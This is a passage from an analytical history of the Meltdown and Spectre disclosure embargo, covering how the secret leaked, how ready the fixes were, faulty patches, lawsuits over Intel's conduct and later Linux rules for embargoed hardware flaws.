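The patches changed the Graz team's mind. In the autumn they noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard on KAISER, sometimes without explaining their changes. "That made it a bit suspicious", Schwarz told the Taipei Times. Gruss said that Amazon had found that a patch made some operations take about 400 per cent longer, yet wanted every Linux user to have it. This made no sense to him, because he thought the patch would matter to only a small group of users. The cover story was least convincing to the Graz researchers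 because they had written KAISER. They concluded that somebody had a much bigger attack, and on Sunday 3 December they tested Fogh's idea and read the kernel's memory.

In late November Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer working at Cyberus, spent part of an evening in Dresden puzzling over Fogh's post with friends. He tested the idea when he got home, and by two in the morning he had code that suggested Fogh was right. Cyberus told Intel at about the same time as the Graz team did.

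Accounts differ by a day on when the Graz team wrote to Intel. The Taipei Times says the team reported on 4 December and heard back on 13 December. The Verge's article, whose opening is reproduced in Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret*, says the researchers wrote on 3 December, as soon as their attack worked. In both accounts, Intel took nine days to reply. The team had a working attack, did not know about the embargo and had promised nothing. A less patient finder might have published, or asked for help in public.

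When Intel did reply, it told the researchers that others had already reported the flaw. It was reluctant at first to let Graz and Cyberus contribute, and connected them with the others only after they pressed. About ten researchers then spoke by Skype every two days and worked through Christmas. The Graz team had expected the usual 90 days for fixes, but learned that publication would come in early January. The embargo held despite these independent discoveries because each team went to Intel first and agreed to the January date.

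### Coincidence or a ripe field

Kocher called the near-simultaneous discoveries "a crazy coincidence" and said his work and the other line of research had nothing in common. The round-up quotes him from a Wired article by Andy Greenberg, who reported that Intel told the Graz researchers they were the fourth to report this class of attack within months. Kocher added that somebody could have found the attack years earlier.

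Fogh disagrees. He compares processor research to drawing a map. Everyone starts from the same published work, so they see much the same unexplored areas and set off in the same directions. Researchers had used cache timing to steal secrets since about 2005. In 2013 a team showed that a processor does much of the work of reading kernel memory before it blocks the access, and several papers built on this in 2016. Others showed that branch prediction leaks information. By the end of that year, he writes, Meltdown was "surrounded on all sides", though most people did not believe the gap contained anything.

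Fogh drew this map after the discovery, and almost any discovery looks inevitable when one lists the work that preceded it. Manion noted that a paper had discussed these security issues as early as 1995, but that could support either side, since the warning was public for two decades and nobody built the attack. Fogh's own history is better evidence for his view. Between 2015 and 2016, he and Gruss worked on the same problem four times without planning to, until they gave up competing and began to collaborate.

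Rough arithmetic also supports his view. If a researcher was equally likely to find the flaw in any month of the 20 years in which vulnerable chips had been on sale, the chance of finding it in a particular eight-month period, such as April to December 2017, would be 8 in 240, or about 3 per cent. It is possible that one extra researcher would find it in that period by chance, but very unlikely that three would.

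Not all the finders were independent, however. Cyberus started from Fogh's post, and Graz had heard the idea from Fogh and learned from the patches that it probably worked. Horn and Kocher are the clearest pair of independent finders. Horn drew on some of the 2016 research, and Kocher's co-authors included Yuval Yarom, who had helped develop the cache-timing methods. Kocher may be right that he and Horn did not influence each other, and Fogh may also be right that both used the same earlier work.

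If so, an embargo in an active field can last only a limited time, however well its members behave. The chip makers could not recall the published papers, and anyone could read them, including people working for criminals or governments. The Graz team's experience also shows how much it helps to know that an attack works. They had known the idea since 2016 but dismissed it, and they succeeded quickly once they inferred from the patches that it worked.

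### The odds that someone talks

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how likely a breach from inside was. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a small chance *p* of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If *N* people know it for *t* years, the chance that at least one of them talks is

P = 1 − exp(−pNt).

Doerr said thousands of people worked on the flaws. If 3,000 people knew for seven months, that makes 1,750 person-years. Nobody has measured *p*, the chance that one person talks in a given year, for an industry embargo, so any value is an assumption. If *p* is four in a million, pNt is 0.007 and the chance of a leak is about 0.7 per cent. If *p* is a hundred times higher, or one in 2,500, pNt is 0.7 and the chance is about 50 per cent.

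The two answers would lead to opposite policies, and the events of 2017 can't settle which is closer to the truth. The secret lasted seven months without an insider clearly revealing it. That is the expected outcome if the low value is right, but it would also happen half the time if the high value is right.

The formula is more useful for comparing plans. Fewer than 3,000 people knew at the start. If 100 knew for the first five months and 3,000 for the last two, the total falls to about 540 person-years.

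| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of a leak if p is 4 in a million | Chance of a leak if p is 4 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people for seven months | 0.7% | 50% |
| 100 people for five months, then 3,000 for two | 0.2% | 19% |

On either assumption, telling people late removes more than half of the risk. A person told two weeks before publication adds only about a fifteenth as much risk as one told at the start, which supports telling small hosts and emergency teams in the last weeks.

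The model treats everyone as equally likely to talk, but someone who has to explain a patch in public is much more likely to let something slip than someone who only installs it. It counts a secret as either kept or lost, so it can't represent a rumour without details or Lendacky's single word. It also assumes that leaks become known, but a sale to criminals or a spy agency would stay hidden.

Above all, it leaves out discovery by outsiders. If Kocher was the only fully independent finder in about seven months, outsiders were finding the flaws at a rate of roughly 1.7 a year. With *p* at four in a million, 3,000 insiders would leak at a rate of 0.012 a year, more than a hundred times lower. One finder is a poor basis for a rate, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, discovery by outsiders would still be the greater threat. With the higher value of *p*, the two are about equal.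 The comparison overstates the danger, because a finder who reports the flaw privately does not end the secret. But the owners of an embargo can reduce this threat only by shortening the embargo, not by telling fewer people.

### Should a wider embargo be shorter?

CERT/CC's rule is that broader cases need shorter embargoes. Manion told the Senate this was because of the growing risk of a leak and the different speeds at which organisations work. In his experience, a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large, and he pointed out that public information had begun to appear in November.

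The formula supports the first reason, because the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the time. If an owner accepts a 10 per cent chance of a leak and assumes the higher value of *p*, 300 people can keep the secret for about 320 days, but 3,000 people can keep it for only about 32.

This embargo is evidence against the rule, because it involved thousands of people and still lasted 216 of its planned 222 days. Cook called the embargo relatively successful and blamed the notification for the trouble. The rule is also hard to apply. Broad cases usually involve many organisations that have to act, some only after others have finished, so they take longer, as this one did in 2017. The rule describes the risk correctly, but an owner cannot decide when to publish from the rule alone.

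A short time limit works better if it applies to the stage of an embargo when many people are told. A small group can first spend months designing the defences, and the larger group can then have a few weeks to test and install them. The chip makers did something like this, but they often told people too late for those weeks to be of much use.

The first public patch also limits how long the secret can last, however many insiders there are. Hansen posted his patches 64 days before the flaws became public. For the first seven weeks, outsiders could see that something was odd but not what it was. The Register described the attack 13 days after LWN remarked on the haste, and the student in Amsterdam posted a result a day later. A team planning an embargo could therefore set the publication date by counting forward from the day the most revealing change has to go public. Torvalds merged page-table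 isolation on 30 December, ten days before the agreed date, and The Register's article appeared three days after the merge.

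## What seven months of secrecy gained and what they cost

The secret came out only six days early. The companies had kept it so that fixes would be ready when users heard of the flaws, and so that no attacks would happen before then. An embargo can also fail after it ends, if the news catches so many people unprepared that the surprise itself does harm. Intel judged the outcome mainly by whether fixes were ready, telling Congress that by early January the industry "was ready to release effective mitigations". Manion described a harder test, in which coordinated disclosure is finished only when updates have been widely deployed.

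### What was ready on 3 January

Microsoft released an advisory and security updates on the day of publication. The updates defended against Meltdown with the company's own form of page-table isolation, which Microsoft's *KVA Shadow* (2018) explains. Readiness elsewhere varied widely.

| Platform | State on 3 January 2018 |
|---|---|
| Windows | Updates released that day; the variant 2 defence also needed Intel's microcode |
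| macOS | Apple's version of page-table isolation already in an update |
| Linux, from the kernel developers | Meltdown defence in a stable kernel since 2 January; no Spectre defence |
| Ubuntu | Patched kernels still on their way on 8 January |
| Google's and Amazon's clouds | Fixed, by the companies' own account two days later |
| Microsoft's cloud | Some machines probably unprotected, with restarts scheduled for 10 January |
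| FreeBSD, OpenBSD and DragonFly | No fixes |

*Summary of the patch status for Meltdown / Spectre* (2018), a tracker that volunteers could consult at the time, lists Ubuntu's patch plans. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, was moving some users to a newer kernel early to speed up patching. Ubuntu 17.04, whose support ended on 13 January, would get no kernel patch.

Intel's statement is therefore true of Meltdown on the main commercial systems and in Linux itself, but it is hard to defend for Spectre. People running the kernel developers' own stable releases had the Meltdown fix a day before publication, but the first fix for Spectre variant 1 reached them 14 days after publication, and the first for variant 2 took 67 days. Linux users were exposed to variant 2 for more than two months after it became public, which the embargo was meant to prevent.

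The embargo's largest gain was in cloud computing. The flaws were most dangerous on shared machines, and a few companies could protect a very large number of customers by patching those machines. If Google and Amazon described their work accurately, the embargo gave them time to close the worst of the exposure before most attackers had heard of the flaws.

### No known attacks, and how little that proves

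Intel had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Better evidence comes from the investors who sued Intel for securities fraud. A hack would have helped their case, but they alleged no reported hacks, as the federal judge noted in her ruling, *In re Intel Corporation Securities Litigation* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2019). At a hearing in March 2019, 14 months after publication, the investors' lawyer said that the researchers were the only people known to have "cracked the code".

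The investors cited a former Intel manager who counted at least 135 pieces of malware meant to exploit Meltdown, Spectre or faults in the patches. This malware is a sign of interest in the flaws, but it doesn't show that anyone lost data, and some of it may have been researchers' test code.

The lack of known attacks in the months before publication is even weaker evidence that none happened, because a spy agency that used Spectre carefully would have left almost no trace. Fred Schneider told the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre* that when hardware violates the assumptions software relies on, then quickly reverses the violation, it may be "essentially impossible to detect".

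How much the silence proves depends on how likely an attack was to come to light. Let *q* be the probability, before looking at any evidence, that someone used the flaws during the embargo, and *d* the probability that the public would have learned of it. If nobody has reported an attack, the probability that one happened is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose *q*, the initial probability that someone exploited the flaws, is 20 per cent. If nine in ten such attacks become known, knowing of none lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If only one in twenty becomes known, it falls only to 19 per cent, so anyone who was worried before should still be about as worried. These figures are illustrative, but attacks through the cache are close to the second case.

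Mass criminal use would have been easier to notice than spying, because stolen passwords get used and victims complain, so the lack of reports is decent evidence that it didn't happen. The lack of reports also raises the question of how much the embargo helped. Attack code was public from January 2018 and many users never install patches, so criminals had plenty of targets, yet they apparently made little use of the flaws. A likely reason, which Schneider gave, is that many other flaws are easier to exploit. Manion also thought Meltdown and Spectre had drawn more attention than their risk deserved.

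The secrecy may have prevented less harm than people assumed in 2017. But the embargo gave the large cloud providers time to protect the machines most worth attacking before attackers could read the papers. We can't tell from the record whether the flaws were never attractive to attackers or became unattractive because defenders acted in time.

### Whose fault were the bad fixes?

Several of the fixes were faulty, and each fault has three possible explanations. Secrecy may have kept out people who could have caught the mistake. The embargo's early end may have cut testing short. Or the work may simply have been hard, in which case the same mistake would have happened even under a perfectly run embargo.

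**Spectre on Linux.** Intel disclosed Spectre to the maintainers of the kernel's x86 code on 21 December 2017, according to *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, Gleixner's (2019) slides for a talk to kernel developers. The maintainers had received a partial account of Meltdown in October. eWeek (2018) quoted Kroah-Hartman as saying that kernel developers heard rumours on 25 October only because another very large operating-system maker had pushed Intel to tell them.

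The x86 maintainers had 13 days, over Christmas, to defend against two attacks of a new kind. They would have had 19 if the secret had held. Gleixner counts three competing sets of Spectre patches, "all broken", and says the discussion led nowhere for lack of information. When one developer suggested waiting for the United States to wake up so that Intel could give a definitive answer, the reply was a list of yes-or-no questions. Gleixner also reproduces a message from after publication whose writer calls the ten days that followed worse than all the work on page-table isolation, and blames missing documentation and hastily assembled code. According to Edge, Corbet told the January panel that some of the patches did not fix what they were supposed to fix.

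The early end of the embargo explains little of the 67-day wait, because it came only six days ahead of schedule. The difficulty of fixing the flaws explains more. On 5 January, the software developer O'Callahan (2018) described a disagreement that only Intel could settle in a blog post, *Meltdown/Spectre Needs Better Disclosure*. Google was presenting Retpoline as a complete fix for variant 2, while kernel developers who seemed to be in touch with Intel called it unreliable on Skylake, one of Intel's chip generations.

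The same developers were fixing Meltdown at the same time, which provides a rough control for the effect of secrecy. They could do that work in public, and they had started in the autumn and finished before the deadline. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of openness, because the Graz team had given them a working prototype of the Meltdown fix and nobody had given them one for Spectre.

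Intel let the developers talk to each other when they worked on Foreshadow, a later flaw. In the discussion that Kosina opened, Gleixner called that work "halfways workable" compared with the "Meltdown/Spectre mess". The developers also had more practice by then, so this isn't a clean test either. But both comparisons support the same conclusion, and Gleixner said that in December he and his colleagues lacked information that Intel had. Most of the blame for the state of the earlier patches belongs to the decision to tell the developers so late.

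Some of the problems secrecy caused would have arisen under any embargo. Linux relies on services such as 0-bot and kernel-ci, which automatically build and test patches that developers post in public. These services don't cover secret patches, and Gleixner wrote that they would need an "embargo mode".

Soon after the flaws became public, users who had installed Intel's microcode updates reported more frequent restarts. Intel first said the problem affected only two chip generations, Broadwell and Haswell, but SecurityWeek then reported it on four more. By then, Intel had released updates for 90 per cent of the processors it had introduced in the previous five years. On 22 January the company told customers, computer makers and cloud providers to stop installing them. *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018), a Reuters report in Fortune, said the patches had followed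 "months of development".

Microsoft then offered Windows users an update that turned off the variant 2 defence, warning that the instability could in some circumstances cause data loss or corruption. The embargo therefore gave users who installed the update no protection against variant 2.

Kocher told the National Academies workshop that the rush to respond had left little time for testing. Although the embargo lasted seven months, the first batch reached outside testers only on Christmas Eve, and the embargo's early end cut their testing time from 16 days to ten.

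The missing six days might have helped a little. Yet Intel didn't withdraw the updates until 22 January, after they had been running on customers' machines for weeks, and it was still looking for the root cause when SecurityWeek wrote. That suggests the testers needed many more kinds of machine and far more time with them. Intel hasn't said when the code was ready to send. If it was ready well before Christmas, the main fault was sharing it late; otherwise, the main cause was the difficulty of the problem.

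After the January update, Windows no longer loaded properly on some AMD computers. On 9 January, according to Fortune (2018), Microsoft paused the update for the affected machines and said that some AMD chipsets did not match the technical documentation AMD had supplied. It later resumed the updates, and Microsoft's *Windows operating system security update for AMD-based devices* attributed the fault to a small subset of older processors.

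The documentation was wrong and would have caused trouble for any change that relied on it, so neither secrecy nor the early break is a good explanation for the problem. AMD had known of the flaws since June and Microsoft since that summer at the latest, and the two could talk. Trying the update on more old machines would have exposed the error. An embargo makes wide trials harder, but a company can test old computers in its own laboratory without telling anybody why.

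**Antivirus programs.** Other Windows users got the "blue screen of death", which Windows shows when it crashes. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that Microsoft blamed antivirus programs whose makers had not yet adapted them to the update. This is the clearest case in which both the secrecy and its early end did harm. Microsoft had told only some antivirus makers, so the others could not prepare, and the early disclosure took six days of preparation from those it had told. Microsoft then withheld the update from machines without compatible antivirus software, which prevented crashes but left those machines unprotected.

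The worst fault was in the Windows 7 fix, and it took almost three months to be discovered. The tables that map a program's memory are also stored in memory, and Windows keeps an entry in the top-level table that points back to the table itself so that the kernel can edit the map. Only the kernel should be able to use that entry. The January and February updates for 64-bit Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 set one of its permission bits to "user" instead of "supervisor", which let any program read and rewrite the map.

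Ulf Frisk, the Swedish researcher who found the mistake in Microsoft's patch, said that it let any process read all of memory at gigabytes per second, TechTarget reported. Meltdown could read at most 503 kilobytes per second and could not write to memory. The patch therefore stopped Meltdown but opened a hole that allowed reading roughly two thousand times faster. Frisk published a tool that used the hole, and CERT/CC (2018) warned that such code was publicly available. The Hacker News (2018) reported that Microsoft issued an emergency patch at the end of March, 85 days after the first update.

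The embargo's early end cannot be the main cause of the mistake, because the mistake was still there in February. Secrecy is also a poor explanation, since Microsoft always writes its patches in private. The most likely cause is the difficulty of fitting a deep change into an old system that nobody had designed for it. The mistake still counts against the embargo's results, because for 85 days some users who installed the patch were easier to attack than users who had not.

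Manion listed further trouble with Dell machines, Lenovo machines running SUSE's Linux, and a VPN program. He blamed the complexity of the flaws and, "in some cases", the lack of lead time. He also counted the lost speed as a cost, since a busy server might need extra capacity to do the same work. No embargo could have prevented the slowdown, but a company with notice could have bought the capacity in advance.

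### The price of surprise

O'Callahan, a skilled developer who had not been in on the secret, described the confusion in his post. Intel said its microcode fixed everything, and Google and Amazon said their clouds were fixed, while Linux developers were visibly still working on Spectre. The name "Spectre" covered several attacks, so when a company announced it had blocked Spectre, nobody could tell what it had done. He asked the chip and cloud companies to say which attacks they had stopped, which they had not, and what they expected customers to do.

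He acknowledged that some of this came from the hurried announcement. But the companies had been meeting since November and could easily have agreed on a set of names and prepared a joint list of what was fixed. Kocher told the workshop that each company took its own approach to customers and the press. The early advice to replace affected processors resulted from the same confusion.

A launch on 9 January would have gone more smoothly for the companies inside the embargo, but DragonFly and small hosts such as Divio would have been just as surprised six days later. A good deal of the harm blamed on the early disclosure was already certain because of the choice of whom to tell.

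### Four verdicts

Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" overall. He thought the companies had followed accepted practice but had worried too much about an early leak, and that they could have told more makers and more governments without changing that practice.

Kosina, who saw the work from inside a Linux company, accepted that the fixes had reached the kernel and the distributions in time. That is true of Meltdown and Foreshadow but generous for Spectre. He also wrote that the episode "definitely had permanent damaging effects" on almost everybody who took part, both personally and in business. He didn't go into detail, but Gleixner's slides include a message pleading with exhausted colleagues to stop and take a weekend off. Manion's account doesn't mention this harm, perhaps because CERT/CC was not involved in the embargoed work. The harm matters for the next embargo, which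 will depend on many of the same volunteers and engineers.

Cook had asked the panel to imagine a break in July. Compared with that, a break six days before the embargo was due to end was a small failure. His argument is sound, but it shows only that seven months of secrecy were better than one. It doesn't settle whether those seven months could have produced working Spectre patches if Intel had told the maintainers in September, for example, which was the question Kosina and Gleixner cared about.

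Huang asked the panel whether embargoes are meant to guard against amateurs or states, and Corbet replied that amateurs were last century's problem. If states had learned of the flaws when the insiders did, as Huang suspected, it would have been better to tell the community about the bugs so everyone could work on the fixes together.

LWN readers argued over the same point that autumn in *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018). One disliked the assumption behind every embargo, that attackers know less than defenders. Another, brooksmoses, answered that knowledge of a flaw comes in degrees. A few agencies may be saving it for one or two valuable targets, but publication makes it available to everyone who can download a program. The commenter added that if only the manufacturer can supply a fix, publishing before the fix exists helps only attackers.

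Brooksmoses's argument is stronger for most users, who had more to fear from common criminals than from a foreign agency. The balance is different for a ministry or a dissident group, because their likely attacker might already have known about the flaws, and an early warning could have persuaded them to move sensitive work off shared machines. Huang's premise that a government was listening remains a guess, but bringing the kernel community in earlier, as he proposed, would have improved the Spectre patches either way.

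### The owner's shares and the owner's sales

Intel helped control who was told about the flaws and asked for more time, while also selling the faulty processors. That conflict of interest would have existed even if everyone at the company had behaved perfectly.

On 29 November 2017, Intel first told computer makers about variant 2. The same day, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold 890,000 Intel shares for nearly $40 million, making a profit of almost $25 million. According to the investors' allegations, as Gonzalez Rogers summarised them, he sold every share the company's rules allowed, about 80 per cent of his holding, in a sale more than ten times larger than any he had made in the previous two years.

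Krzanich, Intel's chief executive, sold his shares under a Rule 10b5-1 plan, a schedule of trades fixed in advance. US law lets executives use such plans as a defence against insider trading charges, on the reasoning that someone who arranged a trade before learning a secret did not trade on it. But when Krzanich changed his plan, 30 days before the sale, Intel had known of the flaws for five months. The investors cited a former Intel security engineer who had no doubt that Krzanich would have been told about them.

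The sale looks bad, but no court in these cases decided whether it was unlawful. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the investors' suit in March 2019 and gave them leave to amend it. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a legal claim, so she did not weigh evidence about what Krzanich knew. Intel submitted a news article naming it the best-performing stock in the Dow Jones index in a first quarter, apparently that of 2018. If so, the sale avoided the January price drop but also missed the recovery.

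A second suit dealt directly with the insider sales. Joseph Tola, a shareholder, sued Intel's officers and directors on the company's behalf, accusing Krzanich of insider trading and the board of failing to oversee security risks, according to the background in Midpage's *Tola v. Bryant* (2022). A California appeal court upheld the dismissal. According to the law firm Severson, the court found that Tola had not shown that a majority of the board had gained from the conduct or was likely to be liable for it, and that at best three directors had been slow to see how serious the flaws were. A shareholder must show this before suing in a company's name, so again the court did not need to settle what Krzanich had done.

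The risk of insider trading extends beyond one executive, because an embargo gives inside information to thousands of people at many companies. AMD's shares rose by nearly 20 per cent in the week the flaws came out, Fortune reported, so an engineer at any of those companies could have profited by buying AMD stock beforehand. One LWN reader pointed out that such trading would be a crime. None of the companies' published accounts mentions a ban on trading each other's shares, though some may well have had one.

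Computer buyers complained that Intel had kept selling chips for seven months without telling them about the flaws. In a class action in Oregon, consumers claimed that the company had extended the embargo past the 2017 holiday season to protect its sales. In January 2022, Judge Michael Simon initially let part of the case proceed. He allowed claims by seven people who had bought devices after 1 September 2017, relying mainly on the allegation that Intel had manipulated the disclosure date.

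Six months later the judge reversed himself and dismissed the whole case in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (Simon, 2022). He agreed with Intel that the claims about delay were speculative, including the claim that 90 days was the normal limit, and that they overlapped with fraud claims he had already dismissed. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal in November 2023 because, according to *Intel's Win In Microprocessor Security MDL Upheld* (Nilsson, 2023), the buyers had not shown that Intel had a duty to disclose.

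The record mostly supports Simon's second ruling. Project Zero granted the extra time, and its parent company had no stake in Intel's Christmas sales. The chosen day, 9 January, was also the day of Microsoft's regular monthly update, which is a more ordinary reason for the date than the end of the shopping season. The fixes were also plainly unfinished. If Intel had completed them in September and had only been waiting for Christmas to pass, it would not have shipped microcode that made machines restart.

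It is harder to say what Intel owed its buyers during the embargo. One LWN reader asked whether a hardware maker is liable for selling parts it knows to be defective, and another answered that software companies surely don't stop selling a program while they secretly prepare a fix. Halting sales would also have revealed the secret immediately. But a buyer of flawed software usually gets the product they paid for once the patch arrives. Someone who bought an Intel computer in December 2017 would lose some of the speed they had paid for to the Meltdown fix. Had they known, they could have bought an AMD machine instead, or waited.

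Four industry groups filed a brief supporting Intel in the Oregon case. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Ninth Circuit Avoids Vulnerability Disclosure Precedent Following Amicus Brief* describes their fear that the case would set a precedent forcing companies to reveal flaws before they had fixes. The groups had an obvious interest, but the fear was reasonable. If everyone who bought a product during an embargo could sue, a company's lawyers would press it to publish early or, worse, to avoid learning about flaws. Huang had worried in January 2018 that lawsuits would make chip makers more secretive about their designs, and recalled that a faulty Pentium chip had once cost Intel about $400 million.

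The outcome removed that pressure, and nothing replaced it. After November 2023, Intel had no judgment against it for the length of the embargo or for the chips it sold during that time. Project Zero was still the only party with the power to say that the companies had taken long enough, and it was a team at Google, which was preparing its own fixes.

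## Written rules and later embargoes since 2018

The courts did not settle how long an embargo may last or whom it should include, but some of the people who had worked through the Meltdown and Spectre embargo wrote rules for the next one. Later embargoes can help show whether the problems of 2017 came from improvising, which written rules should have largely prevented, or arise whenever many organisations share a secret, in which case they should have recurred.

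### The kernel's process for hardware flaws

Linux kernel developers wrote the most detailed rules, *Embargoed hardware issues*, which they published in the kernel's documentation with version 5.3 in 2019 and have revised since. A chip maker or researcher who finds a hardware flaw writes to an encrypted address that reaches Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner. They send anyone with an ordinary software bug to the kernel's regular security team, which has separate rules. In 2017, chip makers had no established route for reporting hardware flaws.

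The hardware team is not a formal body and can't sign an NDA, so it offers a memorandum of understanding, much as Gleixner proposed in 2018. Every developer who joins pledges to keep the information confidential, and anyone who breaks the pledge is excluded from that embargo and later ones. The developers call this "a highly effective deterrent", but outsiders can't check that claim. Companies' lawyers seem content with the memorandum. When the developers tidied the wording in 2024, they noted in the Linux kernel's *Documentation* that open-source lawyers representing the companies involved had approved the changes. In 2018 Bottomley suspected that the lack of a suitable contract had kept most kernel developers out.

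For each flaw, the team picks a few developers who know the affected code and opens an encrypted mailing list for them. The chip maker should then provide a list of everyone else who knows about the flaw, or ought to, so that the developers can contact other operating-system makers and ask them for experts. This directly addresses the hub-and-spoke problem and matches what Linton advised at Black Hat. However, the rules use the word "should", so a chip maker can still withhold its list.

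To add a developer later, the kernel team asks the developer's employer to take part if that employer is already on the list. Otherwise the team informs the chip maker, which has five working days to object and needs a compelling reason; silence counts as consent. The right to object was new in this revision. Under the 2019 text, the developers only told the chip maker who had joined. In 2018 Gleixner had waited almost two months to bring in Kroah-Hartman, whereas under the revised rule a chip maker that fails to answer can delay an expert by a week.

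The developers got less control over extensions than they wanted. In 2018 Lutomirski had asked for a fixed end date and the right to decline an extension. Under the December 2025 version of the rules in the Linux kernel documentation, the parties "negotiate" the end date. The developers ask for the shortest embargo that the work allows, and they object to extensions for conference talks, because they have to keep rewriting secret patches to fit a kernel that changes every day. But no clause lets them refuse an extension, and a developer who published on the original date after the others had agreed to wait would be breaking the pledge. The finder of a flaw can still set a deadline and hold to it, as Project Zero could in 2017, while the people writing the patches can only object to an extension.

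The rules also set no deadline for a chip maker to contact the maintainers, so one could still tell them as late as Intel did in 2017 without breaking any rule. This was Gleixner's main concern. In the discussion that Kosina opened, he wrote that he wanted to hear "ASAP and not when some disclosure manager thinks it's about time". He would rather have a finished fix waiting in a private repository for a month or two than rush towards a date, or have the embargo break early with nothing ready.

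A newer clause has improved testing for some by letting a chip maker's representatives pass the secret patches to the company's own response team, which can share them with industry partners for testing. The kernel developers accept no responsibility if a partner leaks. The clause addresses a problem from 2017, when outside companies had the first microcode for only ten days before the flaws became public. The developers themselves may not use their employers' build farms or automated testing services on embargoed patches, and the process does not include the "embargo mode" that Gleixner wanted from those services.

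Everyone else learns of a flaw on the day the fix is released. A 2023 patch to the Linux kernel's rules made explicit that there is no pre-notification and that fixes become available to everyone at the same time. Small hosts like Divio and projects like DragonFly also got no advance notice in January 2018. The rule treats everyone outside the list equally, but a large cloud company can still get patches early as a chip maker's partner, so the head start that Frazelle and Corbet complained about has survived.

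The developers also publish a list of "ambassadors", people at chip makers, distributions and other companies who can explain the process to their colleagues. In 2019 the list named no one for Intel, AMD, Arm or IBM. By December 2025 it named an ambassador for each, including AMD's Tom Lendacky, whose remark about speculative references had helped outsiders guess at Meltdown.

### Guides that nobody has to follow

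The other rules are advice. In its 2019 report, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worried mostly about leaks. It recommended that hardware makers tell only the people they need to "develop, validate and deploy a mitigation", and that they have a policy for choosing those people. "Deploy" could cover even a hospital's technicians. The Center accepted that the necessary parties might go beyond the "big players", and it included the open-source developers who maintain operating-system code. If the chip makers had followed that advice in 2017, more than a handful of kernel developers would have known about the flaws in good time.

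The Center sided with the companies on telling governments early. It argued that a maker who tells one government comes under pressure to tell others, including adversaries, and that some of them might use the flaw as a weapon. It concluded that governments should not routinely get early notice unless they are essential to the fix. This conclusion came a year after the Senate hearing and did not resolve Thune's complaint.

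The Center also wanted consequences for partners who break an embargo, but not for researchers who report flaws. It suggested tying the benefits of taking part to good behaviour. In practice, this means the mild penalty Woodhouse had described, which is leaving the offender out of the next embargo. That penalty would not affect outsiders who read patches, and they were mostly responsible for exposing the secret in January 2018.

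FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, has also published a guide to multi-party coordination. The Center listed the guide as one of the two documents that people cite most often on disclosure, along with an international standard. Manion had called multi-party disclosure unsolved in 2018, and a year later the Center found that the existing standards and guidance still covered cases with a single maker in far more detail than cases with many.

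CERT/CC has kept revising *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which is now on the web. The guide disclaims any authority to set a standard. It describes disclosure as a loop in which whoever holds the information keeps asking what to do with it and "who else should I tell?", until the answer to the second question is no one. In 2017 Intel, AMD and Arm each had to decide whom else to tell with only partial knowledge of whom the others had told.

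The CERT/CC guide also covers the weeks after publication. It advises makers to track how many users have installed a fix, to consider the work unsuccessful so far if a large share have not, and to spread the word through the press and national response teams. The advice suits a disclosure like that of January 2018, when users faced conflicting claims from Intel, Google and the Linux developers, but it relies on those groups giving consistent information.

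In July 2026, five cybersecurity organisations from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They warn that long embargoes "do not necessarily reduce risk", because attackers may find the same flaw, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even by accident. They also advise makers against blanket NDAs and "silent fixes", meaning patches that don't mention the flaw they repair. The guidance is mainly for a company dealing with a researcher, but its advice on silent fixes conflicts with how Linux developers handle many of their security bugs.

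### Five embargoes compared

| Case | Who was in | How long | How it ended | Who complained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018 | Chip makers, large software and cloud companies, some Linux and FreeBSD developers late on | 216 of 222 days | Outsiders inferred Meltdown from public patches, and Project Zero published | Kernel developers, BSD projects, small hosts, Congress |
| Foreshadow (L1TF), 2018 | Intel, kernel developers and others, all free to talk to each other | Roughly two months or more for the kernel developers | No early leak that the kernel developers reported | Gleixner, about delays in adding experts; OpenBSD, about getting no notice |
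| Copy Fail, spring 2026 | The finders and the kernel's security team | 37 days from report to exploit, with the fix public for the last 28 | The finders published | Distribution developers, whom nobody had warned |
| Dirty Frag, May 2026 | The finder, kernel developers and distributions | 7 days from the report, 5 short of the agreed date | An outsider read a public code change | Few; the outsider objected to the idea that the embargo bound him |
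| Six Linux-related flaws, October 2026 | A bug-buying programme and the maintainers | Ended before most fixes were out | The programme posted its reports to a public list, apparently by mistake | Kroah-Hartman queried each posting |

The table covers five cases in which participants or dated reports describe who knew and how the secrecy ended. The sample is lopsided. The three cases from 2026 are software flaws connected with Linux, and all three went wrong in public. The table leaves out several embargoes that resemble Meltdown's more closely, including the 2019 embargo on MDS, a group of leaks in Intel processors, and the 2023 embargo on Rapid Reset, a weakness in the HTTP/2 web protocol that attackers were already using when companies disclosed it. The comparison can't show how well the kernel's hardware process works, because Foreshadow came before it and the other cases fall outside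 it. Five cases are enough to establish that a problem has come back, but too few to establish how often it does.

In January 2025, a flaw in how AMD processors check the signature on their microcode leaked through a circuit-board maker. Chip makers send fixes to such companies for testing. The kernel's early-access clause determines who is to blame for such a leak but does not make one less likely. Later that year, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft limited the early notice it gives to Chinese firms. A company can shorten its list of recipients in this way once it suspects a leak, but by then it is too late to keep secret the flaw that raised the suspicion.

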